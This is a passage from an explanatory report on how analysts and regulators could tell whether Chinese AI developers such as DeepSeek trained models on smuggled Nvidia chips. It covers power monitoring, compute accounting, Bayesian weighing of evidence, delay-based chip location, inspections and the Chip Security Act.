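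Power use can reveal a working data center but not the chips inside. Infrared images can detect an undeclared data center by its heat, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), and researchers can roughly estimate computing from electricity use. But climate models and molecular simulations also draw a lot of power for long periods, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Software that also analyzes network traffic and processor activity has identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperated.

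Power draw doesn't show whether a site uses Nvidia's chips or Huawei's. A cluster of 2,250 Blackwells, about what V4-Pro needed, would draw roughly 4 megawatts before cooling, and so would a somewhat different number of Chinese processors. Power is more useful for setting an upper limit on how many chips a site can run. A site with a 5-megawatt electricity connection can't be running 20,000 B200s, which would need about 35 megawatts. The same reasoning helped expose Megaspeed, whose imports seemed too large for its disclosed data centers.

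### Compute accounting

Another test is whether a firm's lawful chips could have trained its models. If they couldn't, the firm must have had other chips.

The rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek's V4-Pro gives 6 × 49 billion active parameters × 33 trillion training tokens, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The 6 is there because training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. One multiplication and one addition occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four more operations occur when the training software works out how to correct the error.

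Converting this to chip-hours requires a realistic speed, because chips never sustain their advertised peak. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives the figures needed to estimate one. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million H800-hours. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 330 trillion per second on each chip. V4-Pro needed 2.95 times as many operations, so at V3's speed it would have taken 8.2 million H800-hours.

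| Lawful stock | Time for V4-Pro's final run |
|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s, as reported for V3 | 167 days |
| 10,000 H800s, SemiAnalysis's figure for DeepSeek and its parent | 34 days |
| 330,000 H20s, a third of what the three big groups aimed to buy | 7 days, if communication between chips cost no time |

DeepSeek could therefore have trained V4-Pro on chips that were legal in China. It evidently didn't, since the weights match a GB200 or GB300. The accounting is little help in identifying which chips a developer used, but it gives a rough measure of how much the developer depended on smuggled ones. Unemployment Labs estimated that the real run took two to three months. On this run, the Blackwells saved DeepSeek about three months if its only alternative was its 2,048 H800s, but no time if it had 10,000 H800s free.

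Besides the final run, labs also run experiments, restart failed runs and serve users. If, for illustration, all the research behind V4-Pro took five times as many operations as the final run, it would take less than six months on 10,000 H800s but 2.3 years on 2,048. DeepSeek released V4 only 16 months after V3, so the conclusion depends on whether SemiAnalysis's anonymous sources were right about the number of H800s.

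Other errors could easily change the result by a factor of two. The formula leaves out the extra work of processing long texts, and token counts often leave out the later stages of training, when developers train the model on its own attempts to solve problems. A bigger model may also run less efficiently on older chips. These errors matter little for the big groups, because they own far more lawful chips than a run of this size requires. The method is more informative for much larger models, since a final run with ten times V4-Pro's operations would occupy 10,000 H800s for 11 months.

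Even a clear shortfall would not prove smuggling, because the firm could have rented the rest abroad.

### Weighing what witnesses say

Only people inside a firm, or its suppliers, can give evidence on all five claims. An engineer may know which servers trained a model and what would have happened without them, and a broker may know what the buyer was told. But brokers who testify usually hope for a lighter sentence, and former employees may hold grudges. Senior people may also know less than their titles suggest; Jensen Huang's admission to the Senate, for example, is not evidence about any buyer.

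Bayes' rule is a way to keep such statements in proportion. It starts from the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some lab has at least one smuggled server in China. The odds are 1 to 4. An anonymous official then says that the lab has such servers, and later someone finds a server at the lab's site whose serial number matches a sale to Malaysia. The percentages here are guesses, chosen to show the method:

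| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 20% |
| Anonymous official's claim | 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% |
| Matched serial number | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 97% |

The serial number accounts for most of the rise in the analyst's estimate. Even without the official's evidence, it would have raised the probability that the lab relies on smuggled chips from 20 to 93 percent. Such evidence would seldom turn up even if the lab were guilty, but it is strong because an innocent lab would hardly ever produce it.

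The method also shows how easily people count the same evidence twice. If a newspaper repeats what the official said, the story's likelihood ratio is close to 1 and belief should stay at about 43 percent. An analyst who treats the story as a second, independent source with a ratio of 3 would go up to 69 percent without learning anything new. This is a risk with the two reports about DeepSeek's Blackwells.

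The 97 percent applies only to the claim that the lab has at least one smuggled server. Confidence that the lab depends on smuggled chips should rise much less, because one server holds only eight chips.

### Locating a chip by delay

A chip's response time can also provide evidence of its location. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server at a known place sends a chip a message and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The chip signs its reply with its secret key, which stops another machine from replying in its place.

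If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in China. Over fiber, a signal can travel at most about 1,000 kilometers and back in that time. Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are within that distance, but Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers away. A server in Bangkok would need an answer within about 8 milliseconds to rule out China, because the southern tip of Yunnan is only a little over 800 kilometers away. Private radio links can carry signals faster than fiber, at up to 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would assume the chip could be 50% farther away.

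Slow replies are much harder to interpret than fast ones. One would expect a chip in Shanghai to take 40 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, but a chip in Jakarta with a congested connection could take just as long. Response times can therefore rule out a location in China more easily than they can confirm one, unless the verifier also has a server near the suspected site. For example, a reply to a server in Hong Kong within 1 millisecond would put the chip within 100 kilometers of that server.

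Variation in network delay also makes cheating easier, because a verifier that doesn't want to flag honest customers has to accept their slowest replies. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that every millisecond of tolerance lets a relayed signal come from about 100 kilometers farther away. In their simulations of an ordinary 5G mobile connection, genuine replies varied by 39 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of about 3,900 kilometers, roughly the distance from Singapore to Shanghai. They propose building a radio into the chip's package and using a faster type of 5G service, which cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds and exposed every signal relayed from 300 kilometers away. The design has only been simulated, and it would not help locate chips that Nvidia has already sold.

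Researchers have built a basic version of delay-based location for the H100. Nvidia's version will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald. They estimate that the chip's built-in software would cost under $1 million and a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is less than the price of four B300 servers in Shenzhen in November. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, but note that deliberate delays or control of a verification server could defeat it.

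It also works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network. The servers that allegedly went to China in the Super Micro case could not have responded to a signal on the way. The warning sign would have been that thousands of servers a customer claimed to be using never reported in.

### What inspections can and cannot catch

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten ways to check on exported chips and rate three as highly effective: on-site inspections, delay-based location checks and random return requests. The ratings are based on judgment rather than testing, and reflect how hard each method would be to evade for adversaries up to and including well-resourced organizations linked to a state.

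On-site inspections are good at detecting machines that are missing or don't run. Video inspections are cheaper and are rated moderately effective. United Nations inspectors used fixed cameras to monitor missile test stands in Iraq, and in a data center an inspector could also direct an employee with a camera from room to room. AI can now generate convincing live video of a compliant facility, so the inspector would need to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

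The most unusual proposal is random return requests, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald don't think this would disrupt data centers much, because data centers already replace failed chips. One American supercomputing center replaces about nine in every 2,000 per year.

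BIS could expose a large diversion by asking for a few chips. If a fraction *f* of a company's chips is missing and BIS asks for *n* of them at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. About 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, or 37 percent, were reportedly unaccounted for, so ten requests would have had a 99 percent chance of including a missing chip. If only 5 percent were missing, ten requests would have a 40 percent chance, and BIS would need about 60 to reach 95 percent.

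The scheme requires a registry of who owns which chip, and BIS doesn't have one. Embassy staff would also have to recognize a replica or a chip with another chip's number on it.

A more basic limit of all these checks is that they start where chips are supposed to be. International nuclear inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities in the 1980s and missed the secret weapons program elsewhere. Similarly, an inspector in Malaysia can establish that 2,000 servers are missing but not which Chinese firm has them, and a developer in Hangzhou has no reason to let American inspectors in. Inspections are therefore much better evidence of diversion than of any firm's reliance on the diverted chips.

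### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced location software called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. It uses data reported by servers and the delay in their communications to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Use was optional at first, and Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays the exchange from MIT Technology Review). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) relays Bloomberg's view that the company had shifted from its past opposition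 to tighter controls.

The requirement is aimed at companies like Megaspeed and might have caught that gap much sooner. Its reach is still small. NVIDIA says the software covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, while Megaspeed alone bought about 136,000. A front company that claims to be buying servers for its own use may not count as a neocloud. Operators install the reporting software themselves and can switch it off, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out. Nobody running smuggled chips in China would leave it on, so Fleet Intelligence will mostly produce evidence about honest operators, plus a list of chips that have stopped reporting.

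The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. The bill was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. It had not become law as of early December 2026, but negotiators are considering it for the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

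The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The law's strictness would depend largely on Commerce, which could require signals sent by the chips or accept inspections or statements by the companies themselves. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a lay reader's critique, Rehman (2026) objects that the text specifies "periodic" audits rather than random ones, which would give owners time to prepare. The Super Micro case supports that objection, because the buyer evidently knew when the inspector was coming.

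In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia now runs location software on 100,000 chips, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for customers who cooperate. It is less clear whether it works against customers who don't.

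If Congress passes the bill this month, the requirement may not apply until December 2027, and it covers only chips exported or transferred from then on. It won't locate the hundreds of thousands already smuggled into China.

### From suggestive to conclusive

Evidence about a firm can be ranked by how many of the four claims it settles. The steps below assume the chips are Blackwells, whose presence in China nearly proves that they arrived unlawfully.

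| Grade | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestive | An unnamed source, a supplier's list of partners, or a model that seems too good for the firm's known chips | Everything |
| Partial | Weights or training code that match a restricted chip | Location, arrival, dependence |
| Substantial | Two independent sources that put the chips at the firm's site in China, such as a supplier's invoice and a named witness | The number of chips, dependence |
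| Strong | Serial numbers at that site that match sales records for another country, with no license | Dependence, and perhaps knowledge |
| Conclusive | The same serial numbers, plus training logs that show those machines did the work and accounts that show the firm had no adequate lawful substitute | Knowledge |

Several weak pieces of evidence don't automatically add up to strong evidence. Ten articles that all rely on one official are still only suggestive, but an invoice and a witness can be substantial evidence if they are independent of each other. To show that the firm's managers knew the chips were smuggled, investigators would need further evidence, such as messages in which the managers discuss the route, or a price that only a smuggled chip could command.

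Outsiders are unlikely to get conclusive evidence, because it includes the firm's own logs. US intelligence agencies might already have this evidence but be unwilling to publish it, in which case the public would have to take the government's word.

### Evidence against reliance

A firm that had rented its chips could clear itself fairly easily. It would need to show a rental contract, the operator's billing records and signed location signals from the chips during the training run. Compute accounting would then provide a check. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud operators calculate each customer's total computation by multiplying the chips' peak speed, the share of that speed in use, the seconds of work and the number of chips. If an operator in Thailand had records of about 10²⁵ operations for DeepSeek in the months before April 2026, they would match the computation needed to train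 V4-Pro almost exactly. Records of a tenth as much would not settle whether DeepSeek had relied on smuggled chips.

An inventory by an independent auditor would also help if the firm could not choose the auditor or the date, but it would cover only the sites the firm disclosed. Traces of Hopper or Huawei chips in the weights of a firm's best model would be evidence that the firm does not depend on Blackwells, though the Hopper traces could come from smuggled H100s.

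A firm's denials are weak evidence that it doesn't rely on smuggled chips, and so is the absence of a scandal. Under the assumptions used earlier, a company that needs four smuggling rings to supply 20,000 chips has about a 19 percent chance of being exposed. A guilty company would stay unexposed 81 percent of the time and an innocent one nearly always, so the absence of exposure has a likelihood ratio of about 0.81. It would lower a 20 percent probability of guilt only to 17 percent.

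Checking whether a developer's models arrive late, the test suggested earlier for Zhipu, should be more informative and works for any developer that rents chips abroad. If BIS refuses the rental licenses and a developer still releases its next model on time, at a scale that its lawful chips could not support, the case that it has smuggled chips becomes much stronger. If its releases are delayed by six months or more, it probably had no large hidden stock.
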